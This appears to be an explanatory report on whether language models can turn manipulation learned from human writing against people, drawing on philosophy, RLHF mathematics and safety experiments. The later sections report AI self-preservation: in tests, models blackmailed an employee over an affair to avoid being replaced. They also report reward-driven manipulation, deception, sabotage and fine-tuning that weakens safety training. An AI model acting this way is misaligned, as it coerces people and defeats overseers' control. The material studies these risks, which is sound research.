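# Could AI systems use the patterns they learned from people to manipulate people?

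## How language models learn patterns, and what counts as manipulation

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of human writing. They can write, converse, and take actions using tools such as a browser or an email account. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. The writing they learn from includes examples of people informing and comforting one another, as well as flattering, pressuring, deceiving and blackmailing one another. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and law have asked whether a model could use those techniques on its users, or on people its users target. The answer depends partly on what a model learns from text and partly on which kinds of influence count as manipulation, a question philosophers have not settled.

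### From predicting words to answering people

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "Pay me by Friday or I will tell your", a model might give "wife" a probability of 0.30, "boss" 0.20 and "umbrella" almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. If the original text continued with "wife", the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is about 1.2 here. If the model had given it only 0.01, the penalty would have been about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

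Nobody tells the model what a threat is, but threats have a structure (a demand, a deadline, a person whose good opinion the victim needs). A model that learns this structure will predict the sentences in a threat better than one that doesn't.

This stage is called pretraining. It produces a system that can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. They may train it to imitate example answers. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model that scores answers, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score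 of B)). Under this assumption, raters choose A half the time when the scores are equal and about 88 percent of the time when A scores 2 points higher. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The score reflects what raters approved of, which may not be what was true or good for them.

### Reciting a scam and composing one

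A model has memorised a scam letter if it reproduces the letter word for word from its training text, such as the famous one in which an official's widow needs help moving a fortune abroad. But suppose a user tells the model that a stranger has just lost her husband, sings in a church choir and is behind on the mortgage. If the model writes a new letter in which a fellow parishioner offers her a small bridging loan, it has generalised, meaning that it has applied a learned pattern to a case that was not in its training text.

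If a language model could only repeat letters it had memorised, the problem would be modest, because filters can match the wording of an existing letter and anyone who wants it can already copy it from a web page. AI manipulation becomes a serious concern only when a model can write a new letter fitted to one person's circumstances, with no earlier version to match or copy. The same ability lets a model change its approach in the middle of a conversation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists this real-time adjustment among its reasons for treating persuasion by AI as a new kind of risk. It adds that long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of these exchanges.

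Language models store certain passages verbatim, at rates researchers have measured, and also recombine patterns into text that matches no single source. The boundary between the two is sometimes blurry, as with a stock letter in which only the names have been changed. Researchers also disagree about how well models understand people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite evidence that models learn to infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, and note that other researchers contest it.

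### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or actions through communication. El-Sayed and colleagues divide it into rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The same conversation can include both. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise while also shaming a client about his body.

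To deceive someone is to cause a false belief on purpose. Most writers on AI treat deception as one form of manipulation, since people can also manipulate with the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and brings up real, recent crashes. "On purpose" is hard to apply to software because researchers disagree about whether language models have purposes. El-Sayed and colleagues instead use a definition from earlier work by Park and colleagues, the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition excludes a chatbot that gets a date wrong, but it includes a shop's chatbot that keeps falsely telling customers stock is running out because the line closes sales, whatever goes on inside the chatbot.

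Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. The victim can reason well and still hand over money, because she understands the threat. Blackmail is therefore, strictly speaking, coercion rather than manipulation. It still belongs in this report because a model would learn both from the same text, and because a blackmailer who is bluffing also deceives.

Nudging, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means steering people towards better choices without forcing them, often by changing how the options are presented. For example, a cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might mention a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent death rate. Defenders point out that something has to go at eye level and that the surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other. Robert Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*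 (2018) that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this hardly entitles one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Chatbots raise the same issue whenever they answer, because every answer has to put something first.

### The dispute over what makes influence manipulative

Noggle's survey, revised in March 2026, starts with ordinary tactics such as charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgement. No single account of manipulation covers all of them well.

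Some philosophers now describe manipulation as interfering with a person's reasoning, rather than bypassing it. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator exploits a person's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make her respond badly. Taken literally, the idea that manipulation bypasses reason covers almost nothing except hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popular culture imagines them. It leaves out guilt trips, because the target still deliberates. Widening the idea to include any non-rational influence would make dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation.

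Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation by concealment instead. "Manipulation is hidden influence", they write in a 2019 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects and a good deal of online targeting. It also explains the damage to autonomy, since people can't weigh or resist an influence they don't know about. But it has trouble with open tactics, such as a teenager nagging for a phone. Carroll and colleagues, who think manipulation probably has to be covert, would use the word coercion when a person sees the influence and does not assent to it, though that seems a strong word for nagging.

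Trickery accounts widen the notion of deception. In Noggle's early version, from 1996, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their proper standards. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation; Iago causes both in Othello. But charm and emotional blackmail don't have to cause anything false or unsuitable, and the pressure account fits them better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it despite being unconvinced. Hardly anyone claims that all manipulation is pressure, so some philosophers define it as trickery or pressure. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen gives up on strict definition and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that cases share to different degrees.

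These accounts differ on whether a truthful but frightening health warning is manipulative. Suppose a smoker who already knows the risks sees a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. The photograph adds fear but no information. If all non-rational influence is manipulative, then so is the warning, which few people want to say. The warning is not manipulative under the hidden-influence account, because anyone can see why the picture is there, or under the pressure account, because whoever printed it does not penalize a smoker who ignores it. Under trickery accounts, the answer depends on whether the fear suits the danger, and lung cancer is a reasonable thing to fear.

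Suppose a chatbot gives the smoker the same true facts in the same alarming tone, but does so because the company running it sells nicotine gum and has told it not to mention this. The fear is still proportionate, but the smoker now mistakes a sales pitch for disinterested concern, which counts as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. A researcher who counted manipulative sentences in the transcript would find none, because the wording of the warning is the same.

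Researchers who want to measure manipulation still need a rule for what counts. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, contrasts a model that gives facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push someone into a harmful choice. The warning on the cigarette packet falls between the two. The company's study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses a narrower rule, under which an appeal to fear counts as manipulation only if the model exaggerates a real danger or invents one. A truthful warning is therefore not manipulation, which roughly matches the trickery account.

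It also leaves someone to decide how much fear is too much, and the other tactics on their list, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, require similar judgments. An automated judge (itself a language model) matched expert labels with 94.8 percent accuracy on clear-cut examples, but its accuracy against human labels fell to 57.3 percent on a set heavy with borderline cases. In a small further exercise, agreement between the experts and the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between the experts and lay raters was −0.046. Counts of manipulative tactics are therefore probably reliable for blatant cases but unreliable for subtle ones.

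If manipulation requires intent, perhaps software cannot manipulate anyone. Some philosophers accept that, or speak only of "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk drops the requirement of intent and asks whether the influencer cared if its method gave the person real reasons. Carroll and colleagues keep a minimal notion of intent that makes no claim about an inner life. They require the behaviour to be part of a systematic pattern that serves some objective, because even a model with random settings could produce a manipulative sentence by chance. This seems the most workable test for AI, since experimenters can change the objective and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

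### How often, and how well

Propensity, one of two quantities that recur in the evidence, is how often a model uses manipulative tactics under given conditions. Akbulut and colleagues compute it as the share of a model's responses that contain at least one tactic from a list of eight. The same model may behave quite differently under different instructions, so the conditions matter as much as the figure.

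Efficacy is how much a model's conversation changes what people believe or do, compared with a control group. Say that 50 of 100 people change their minds after talking to a model, and 30 of 100 do so after reading a leaflet. The difference is 20 percentage points. Researchers often report an odds ratio instead: odds of 50 to 50 divided by odds of 30 to 70, or about 2.3. (This does not make the first group 2.3 times as likely to change their minds; they are about 1.7 times as likely.)

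A measure of efficacy cannot by itself show that manipulation changed people's minds. The model may have persuaded them with a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy. Efficacy and the frequency of manipulative tactics also need to be measured separately. A model may often use guilt trips so clumsy that they put people off, and in the Google DeepMind study, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success.

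### Three routes from learned technique to target

In instructed manipulation, a user or an operator (the business that deploys the model) tells the model to manipulate someone and relies on its skill to do so. To assess this route, researchers need to know whether the model complies and, if it does, how well its messages work on real people compared with a control group. It also helps to know whether the user or operator could have done as well without the model.

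Training can give a language model an incentive to manipulate people even if nobody intends it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. When people rate a model's answers, the score depends on the rater's state of mind, which the answers themselves affect. A model can therefore raise its score by influencing the rater without improving the answer. As a possible example, they mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because confident prose persuades raters. An incentive doesn't prove that a model acts on it, since training may be too short or the data too limited for the model to learn the behaviour. Stronger evidence comes from comparing models that differ only in what their training rewarded.

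In unprompted manipulation, a model uses a manipulative tactic to complete a task, though nobody asked it to. The concern is greatest with agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps by themselves. An agent told to get a contract signed by Friday might invent a rival bidder. To study this behavior, researchers have to give a model a goal, keep any hint of manipulation out of the instructions, and count how often it manipulates. One condition in the Google DeepMind study comes close to this. The experimenters gave the model a covert goal of swaying the participant, did not direct it to use manipulative tactics, and told it not to deceive. They had still asked for persuasion, though, so if the model used a guilt trip, only that choice of method was unprompted.

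These routes can be hard to tell apart. A model whose training rewarded sales may later frighten a customer, even though its operator only asked it to serve them. The transcript would look much the same if the operator had told the model to frighten the customer, or if the model had come up with the tactic itself to finish the job. To distinguish these cases, an investigator would need the instructions the model received and, if those didn't call for frightening the customer, some record of how its developers trained it.

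## The argument that copied patterns could be used on people

The case for worrying about any of the three routes rests on five claims:

1. Human writing contains a great many examples of manipulation.
2. Language models learn the techniques as skills that carry over to new situations.
3. The techniques work on live people when a model uses them.
4. An instruction, a reward in training or a goal directs the skill at somebody.
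5. Existing barriers, such as a model's refusals or the target's own suspicion, do not reliably stop it.

All five claims have to hold at once, for the same model, before anyone comes to harm. Researchers mostly test them separately and on different models, so there could be good evidence for each claim while the conclusion remained weakly supported. For instance, a model without safety training might write effective blackmail letters, while the product people use refuses to write any.

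### What would support each claim

Hardly anyone disputes that human writing is full of manipulation, and a developer could confirm it by searching the training text. Carroll and colleagues point to novels as one source and warn that the manipulation can be difficult to filter out because it can be subtle. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, adds that the text includes instruction in persuasion techniques. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, thinks it misleading to speak of manipulative patterns in text that a model reproduces, because a sentence like "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. That seems right about single sentences. But a novel usually also shows what the speaker wanted and how the listener took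 it, and a model can use this context when it predicts the next word.

Training experiments and research on the inner workings of models provide evidence that models learn manipulation as a reusable skill. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate a vast cast of characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. In one of their examples, a pretrained Claude model completed a short story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, which is most of what a manipulator needs to track.

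Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, also draw on studies of models' internal activity. In one, Chen and colleagues found a pattern of activity that makes a model behave in an "evil" way. This pattern breaks down into smaller ones, including one for "psychological manipulation", and these are active when the model processes human writing that illustrates them. So the model seems to use the same representation for manipulation in a text and in its own replies. However, current methods may be better at finding representations that survive from pretraining than ones that post-training created, which would make such reuse look more common than it is.

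Whether the techniques work on live people is a separate matter, and only experiments with human participants and a control group can settle it. Jones and Bergen take seriously the possibility that language models make little difference here. Advertisers and political campaigns have been refining persuasion for a long time, and a model may not improve on their best messages. If both sides of a dispute use models, the effects might also cancel out. (That is no comfort to the target of a scam, who hears from only one side.)

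The evidence on what causes the skill to be used on someone differs by route, as described above, while trials of safeguards and records of everyday use provide evidence about the barriers. Models may lack one barrier that restrains people. Jones and Bergen observe that language models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from deceiving one another. A model could therefore keep arguing for an immoral position under pressure that would make a person give in. Incident reports are relevant to all five claims, though they may lack the detail needed to explain why the model behaved as it did.

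### Imitation and feedback

Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation that no designer intended, and they trace it to two sources. A model may imitate manipulative behaviour in its training data, or it may learn to manipulate because developers optimise it for human feedback such as approval, clicks or viewing time. As an example of the second, they describe a recommender system that is rewarded when people keep watching. It nudges people into a long video series, and after several episodes they continue so as not to have wasted the time.

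Their account of incentives uses a causal diagram of a recommender system adapted from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). As the designers intended, the system chooses which posts to show a user, the user's interests affect whether he clicks on them, and each click counts as reward. But the posts can also change the user's interests, which affects his later clicks. So if some change in the user would raise the total reward, the system has an incentive to bring that change about.

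The system can do this without a record of the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who each click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Such interests never appear in the data, but they affect the reward, and the system can still learn by trial and error which sequences of posts increase it.

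Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system with such an incentive exploits it only if it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where posts couldn't change anyone's preferences. They tested for this in a simulation. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, and so more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

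The learning algorithm learned to manipulate the simulated users. With left-wing users, it first tested their response to centrist and left-wing articles, then for a while showed them mostly right-wing articles that they were unlikely to click, and afterwards benefited from the more partisan users it had produced. It exploited every type of user except centrists. The researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulation themselves, in a form they call greatly simplified, so we can't infer from the result how easily real readers polarise. But it shows that a standard algorithm can discover manipulation that nobody described to it, provided that the manipulation increases its reward.

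The same diagram fits language models if replies replace posts and ratings replace clicks, although in 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied it to them. When a rater scores a single reply, the model has little chance to influence the rater before the score. It has more chance in a long conversation, where it might flatter a user early on so that its later answers get a warmer reception. Looking only at the reward would still miss manipulation learned by imitation, because a model can copy a guilt trip from a novel even if nothing in its training rewarded guilt trips.

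### How much a small reward can do

Imitation and feedback come together in a formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse reward training with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers subtract from the average reward a number, β, multiplied by a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible model under this rule gives each reply

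new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets the reward dominate. The expression is an old one, known in statistical physics as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes. It is also quite general: *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to rewards for verifiably correct answers as well as to rewards based on human preferences.

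Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether to buy a kettle today or wait. Before reward training, the chatbot falsely replies 1 percent of the time that the last kettle is about to sell. This reply earns one point more than the honest replies, which all earn the same. If β is 0.5, the false reply's weight grows by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, from 0.01 to 0.074. The honest replies keep their combined weight of 0.99, so the false reply's share becomes 0.074/(0.074 + 0.99), or about 7 percent. If β is 0.2, the factor is exp(5), or about 148, and the share reaches about 60 percent. The starting point matters just as much:

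| Starting probability | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.15% | 18% |

The old probability in the formula comes from imitation, and the exponential comes from feedback. A technique that the pretrained model almost never uses needs a very large reward to become common, and one with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the reward. If raters notice the trick and score it one point lower, then at β = 0.2 its probability falls from 1 percent to about 0.007 percent. Training of this kind should therefore reduce the manipulation that raters recognise and dislike, and increase the manipulation that they enjoy or overlook.

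The example uses invented figures and leaves out a good deal. The formula describes the best possible outcome of training, which real training only approximates. A model typically learns from the replies it produces during training, and a reply with a probability of 0.001 percent may never appear. In 10,000 attempts, it has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once.

The formula also treats every reply separately, but rewarding one reply changes the same internal numbers that produce all the others. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people. They argue that the training strengthens the sort of character who would do both. If they're right, developers could make a rare manipulative reply common by rewarding something related to it, and the calculation above would understate the risk.

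The reward is also an imperfect measure of what people want. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed only 68 and 72 percent of the time, and a model can learn to exploit the flaws in a reward model trained on such judgments. The example assumes that the rater stays the same, so it leaves out the path in the recommender diagram where a system changes the person who will later reward it.

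### Intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. All of them are hard to measure.

By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none was better, judged by the system's own goals and model of the world. This is hard to apply to a language model because researchers can't simply read its model of the world. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it could help to watch how a system adapts. If a user stops responding to flattery and the chatbot starts making him feel guilty instead, keeping its influence over him, the behaviour looks planned.

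On the hidden-influence account, influence must be covert to count as manipulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes covertness in its definition. Experimenters could ask participants whether they noticed being influenced, but participants may be mistaken, or may say yes because the question suggests it. It is also unclear what participants would have to be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. A woman might know that she is talking to an AI but not know that a reward for sales shaped its replies.

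People's views shift all the time, so a researcher measuring harm has to estimate how a person would have changed without the system. The researcher then has to decide which differences count as harm. Some influence is intended. A program that chooses mathematics exercises, for example, is useless unless it changes what students believe. Other influence may do good even though it works through inertia, as when changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a single definition, but argue that precautions shouldn't wait for one.

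### Can a pattern-matcher manipulate anyone?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot has no intentions in the literal sense. In their view, it plays characters drawn from its training text, such as the rejected lover or the rogue AI of science fiction, with no true self behind them. A common objection is that software which only predicts text cannot manipulate or deceive, because it has no intentions. They don't find the lack of intentions very reassuring, because a person whom a chatbot persuades to send money still loses it, even if the chatbot was only playing a role.

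They also describe how role-played deception would show in a model's behavior. In their example, someone has prompted a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play a dishonest dealer well, the model has to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. An investigator could pose as each buyer in turn and compare the answers, without any theory about the model's mind.

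Klenk's account defines manipulation by indifference to giving people real reasons, rather than by intent, so it also covers manipulation that nobody planned. For example, some website software tests rival designs and automatically installs whichever performs best. The winning design may make a subscription exhausting to cancel, even though the site's owner never meant to trick anyone. The account handles such cases well but may cover too much. Reward training selects both honest and flattering answers because raters like them, and it isn't obvious when that counts as indifference.

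*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that a court could also impute an intention to an AI system based on its designers, its user, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects.

A lack of intent may change who is to blame, but it doesn't protect the person being manipulated. If a model is only playing parts, its behavior should also depend heavily on context, and a different opening to the conversation could bring out a different character. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about pretrained models and were unsure how far their account applies after reward training.

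### Ability and inclination

A model may have learned every manipulative technique and still hardly ever use one, just as most adults could write a blackmail letter but very few ever do. Some evidence supports this. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of a model's replies when they explicitly steered it towards such tactics, but in only 8.8 percent when they told it to persuade without specifying how. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), unmodified models made no unprompted attempts to persuade people on plainly harmful topics. Safety training may even weaken the ability itself. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) argues that this training makes models portray deceitful, selfish or cruel fictional characters less faithfully.

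How reassuring this is depends on how the manipulation comes about. When a user orders it, the model only has to comply and needs no inclination of its own. Reward training can also create the inclination, as it did with the kettle. And a model's inclinations are easier to change than a person's. In the *Emergent Persuasion* experiments, the rate of persuasion attempts on plainly harmful topics rose from 0 to 82 percent after further training on examples of an "evil" persona.

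The objection is stronger when applied to ordinary commercial products that nobody has instructed to manipulate people or rewarded for doing so. In that case, the answer depends on how often they are found to do it. But even a low rate can produce many cases. If one reply in 10,000 were manipulative, a service that sends ten million replies a day would send 1,000 manipulative ones daily.

### Whether a copy can outdo the original

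Even if a model that learns persuasion by copying people could never become more persuasive than they are, it would be persuasive enough for many purposes. A model with only the skill of a mediocre con artist could still do harm, because it could write to thousands of people at once, at any hour and at almost no cost. Jones and Bergen treat speed and low cost as risks in their own right, however persuasive each message is.

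A model trained to imitate people can also surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in those records. It did this by choosing the move to which it assigned the highest probability. This works because players blunder in different ways, so no single blunder is as common as the good move.

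Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, reproduced the effect with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20 percent of the facts and made different errors about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small and now old model, on the experts' statements. It answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, because the right answers recurred across experts while the wrong ones varied.

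A model can also benefit from learning whom to copy on which subject, but only if the people who know most about a subject also write most about it. Or the model can combine knowledge that was spread across different people. A swindler knows how to win a stranger's trust and an oncologist knows what cancer patients fear most, and a model that has learned from both might put the two together.

Persuasion probably meets these conditions less well than chess does. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote then preserves. People may well share mistaken ideas about what persuades. Written text also records what people said far more often than whether it persuaded anyone, so a model may have little evidence about which persuaders to copy.

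Reward training doesn't have this limit, because it can favour whatever works, including methods that are rare in human writing. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go better than they can. Jones and Bergen suggest that rewarding a model for persuading people could likewise produce arguments that work for reasons its developers don't understand. Experiments that set models against expert human persuaders can test this more directly than a comparison with Go.

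## Training experiments that trace manipulative behaviour to its source

### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to simulated emails. The emails showed that another model would soon replace it, and that the employee responsible for the change was having an affair. In test runs, the model threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead with the replacement. Anthropic then tested other companies' models in the same scenario, letting all of them read the mail and send messages without anyone's approval. *Anthropic finds answer*, an article by Bölling for the German technology site heise, reports blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4, 95 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

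Nobody had told the models to threaten anyone, and they were free to accept the replacement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a version of the test in which the model's goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that it couldn't serve those interests after a shutdown. It acknowledged that using the affair might count as blackmail, but called the matter "an ethical gray area" and decided that the stakes were high.

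Anthropic described the scenarios as highly constructed and unlike ordinary use. The designers supplied a goal, a threat to that goal and a secret that could remove the threat, so 96 percent is the rate within a story that makes blackmail tempting. It is no guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail someone in a real company. (Reports from actual use, which come later, do include an agent that deceived a real software maintainer.)

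The blackmail rate also depends on the details of the scenario. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reused the scenario with an experimental version of the model Qwen3.6-27B and four goals. The model blackmailed in 42 of 240 runs when the goal was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator writes) and in 23 of 240 when it was in a list of background facts. Only one goal raised the rate, and only when it was in the system prompt. It told the model to focus on "what works rather than theoretical ethical concerns". That instruction goes some way towards asking for blackmail, so the distinction between unprompted and instructed manipulation is less clear in these tests than it first appears.

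The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that the original study by Lynch and colleagues found more blackmail when a model's written reasoning treated the scenario as real. If this belief caused the increase, the tests understate how often models would resort to blackmail in a real office. But those runs may have differed in other ways. In the Qwen experiments, telling the model that the deployment was real did not clearly change the blackmail rate, though the model seldom voiced suspicion even without being told.

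### What happened when Anthropic retrained Claude

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for the manipulative behaviour. Claude's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI acts in a dramatic story. They think the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the test had the model working alone with an email account.

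Part of their evidence comes from a related test in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects one character from the many that a model can play. The good behaviour seems to belong partly to that character, and a different name seems to make the model more likely to play another. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

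The evidence against the other two explanations is thinner. The researchers gave several versions of a smaller model further reward training, and the models' behaviour improved, even in the version with no special preparation. However, the researchers used only the parts of reward training that target harmlessness. Those parts probably did not cause the blackmail, but training for coding or other skills may have contributed.

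The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant meets a temptation like those in the tests and doesn't give in. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts made the same choices but gave more of its ethical reasons. Training on them cut the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 percent.

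Another set of transcripts contained no temptations. Instead, users asked for advice on ethical problems, and the assistant gave thoughtful answers. Training on these transcripts worked as well as training on the largest set of temptations, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate fell only from 22 percent to 19 percent. The quality of the reasons apparently mattered more than how closely the examples resembled the test.

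They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because they cover only the blackmail test and the training began at an earlier stage. Many of the stories showed a character staying calm in a difficult conversation or setting a boundary, while the narrator explained the character's thinking. The stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through later reward training.

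A model may do well on this test only because it has learned the test itself. Bölling reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on imitations of the test. In situations very different from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Whether the cure identifies the cause

In a post on X that Bölling quotes, Anthropic blamed the blackmail on "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The success of the stories fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Stories about kind AIs could give a model a good habit without cancelling anything it had learned from stories about evil ones. The advice transcripts also worked, even though they weren't stories. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain.

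A better test is to remove the suspect text, train a model from scratch and see whether the behaviour goes away. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with small models in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them bad. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to it. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action. The researchers wrote the added examples to match the first set of questions, and none of them matched the second set.

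| Training text | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI made a real difference, which gives Anthropic's explanation some support. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including neutral discussion, so we can't tell how much the text about AI villains contributed. Adding many more bad examples had little effect, and none on the unmatched questions. A model that guessed would score 50 percent, so the result in the first row looks more like a lack of preference than a preference for bad behaviour.

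The good examples worked about equally well whether or not the researchers had first removed the other text about AI, so they help even without the text suspected of causing the bad behaviour. After post-training, the model with added bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour a model has seen often may be easier to train away. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with added good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time and the ordinary model 34 percent. These models were too small to act as agents, so the study measured which of two actions they picked. Nobody knows how well those choices predict blackmail.

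All of this concerns text about AI, but a model might also learn to mistreat people from stories about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small body of text) on third-person stories about fictional humans. The models then gave harmful advice to users who insulted them and stayed helpful to everyone else. Only human characters did this in the stories, and 100 stories of sabotage, 1.7 percent of the training text, were enough to produce the effect. This comes closer than any of the blackmail research to showing that a model can use a pattern learned from people against people, although giving bad advice in response to an insult is closer to sabotage than to manipulation. The stories also came late in training, and Tice and colleagues found that text added late changes a model more than the same kind of text spread throughout pretraining.

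Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, go further and propose that models learn the structure of stories. A long conversation would then tend to move towards conflict and resolution because so much human writing does. They reviewed other people's studies and ran no experiments. They also raise the serious objection that developers repeatedly retrain models on human judgments, which makes it hard to trace a finished model's habits back to storytelling in its pretraining text.

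### Narrow training that spreads

Training can also make a model behave worse in situations the training didn't cover. The best-known example is the insecure code study by Betley and colleagues, mentioned earlier. According to Rigby and colleagues, Casademunt and colleagues followed up by tracing the resulting misbehaviour to identifiable patterns in a model's internal activity, and found a training method that reduces it. Rigby and colleagues also describe a study by He and colleagues in which training on as few as 100 carefully chosen harmless examples raised the success rate of attacks on a safety-trained model from below 20 percent to above 70 percent.

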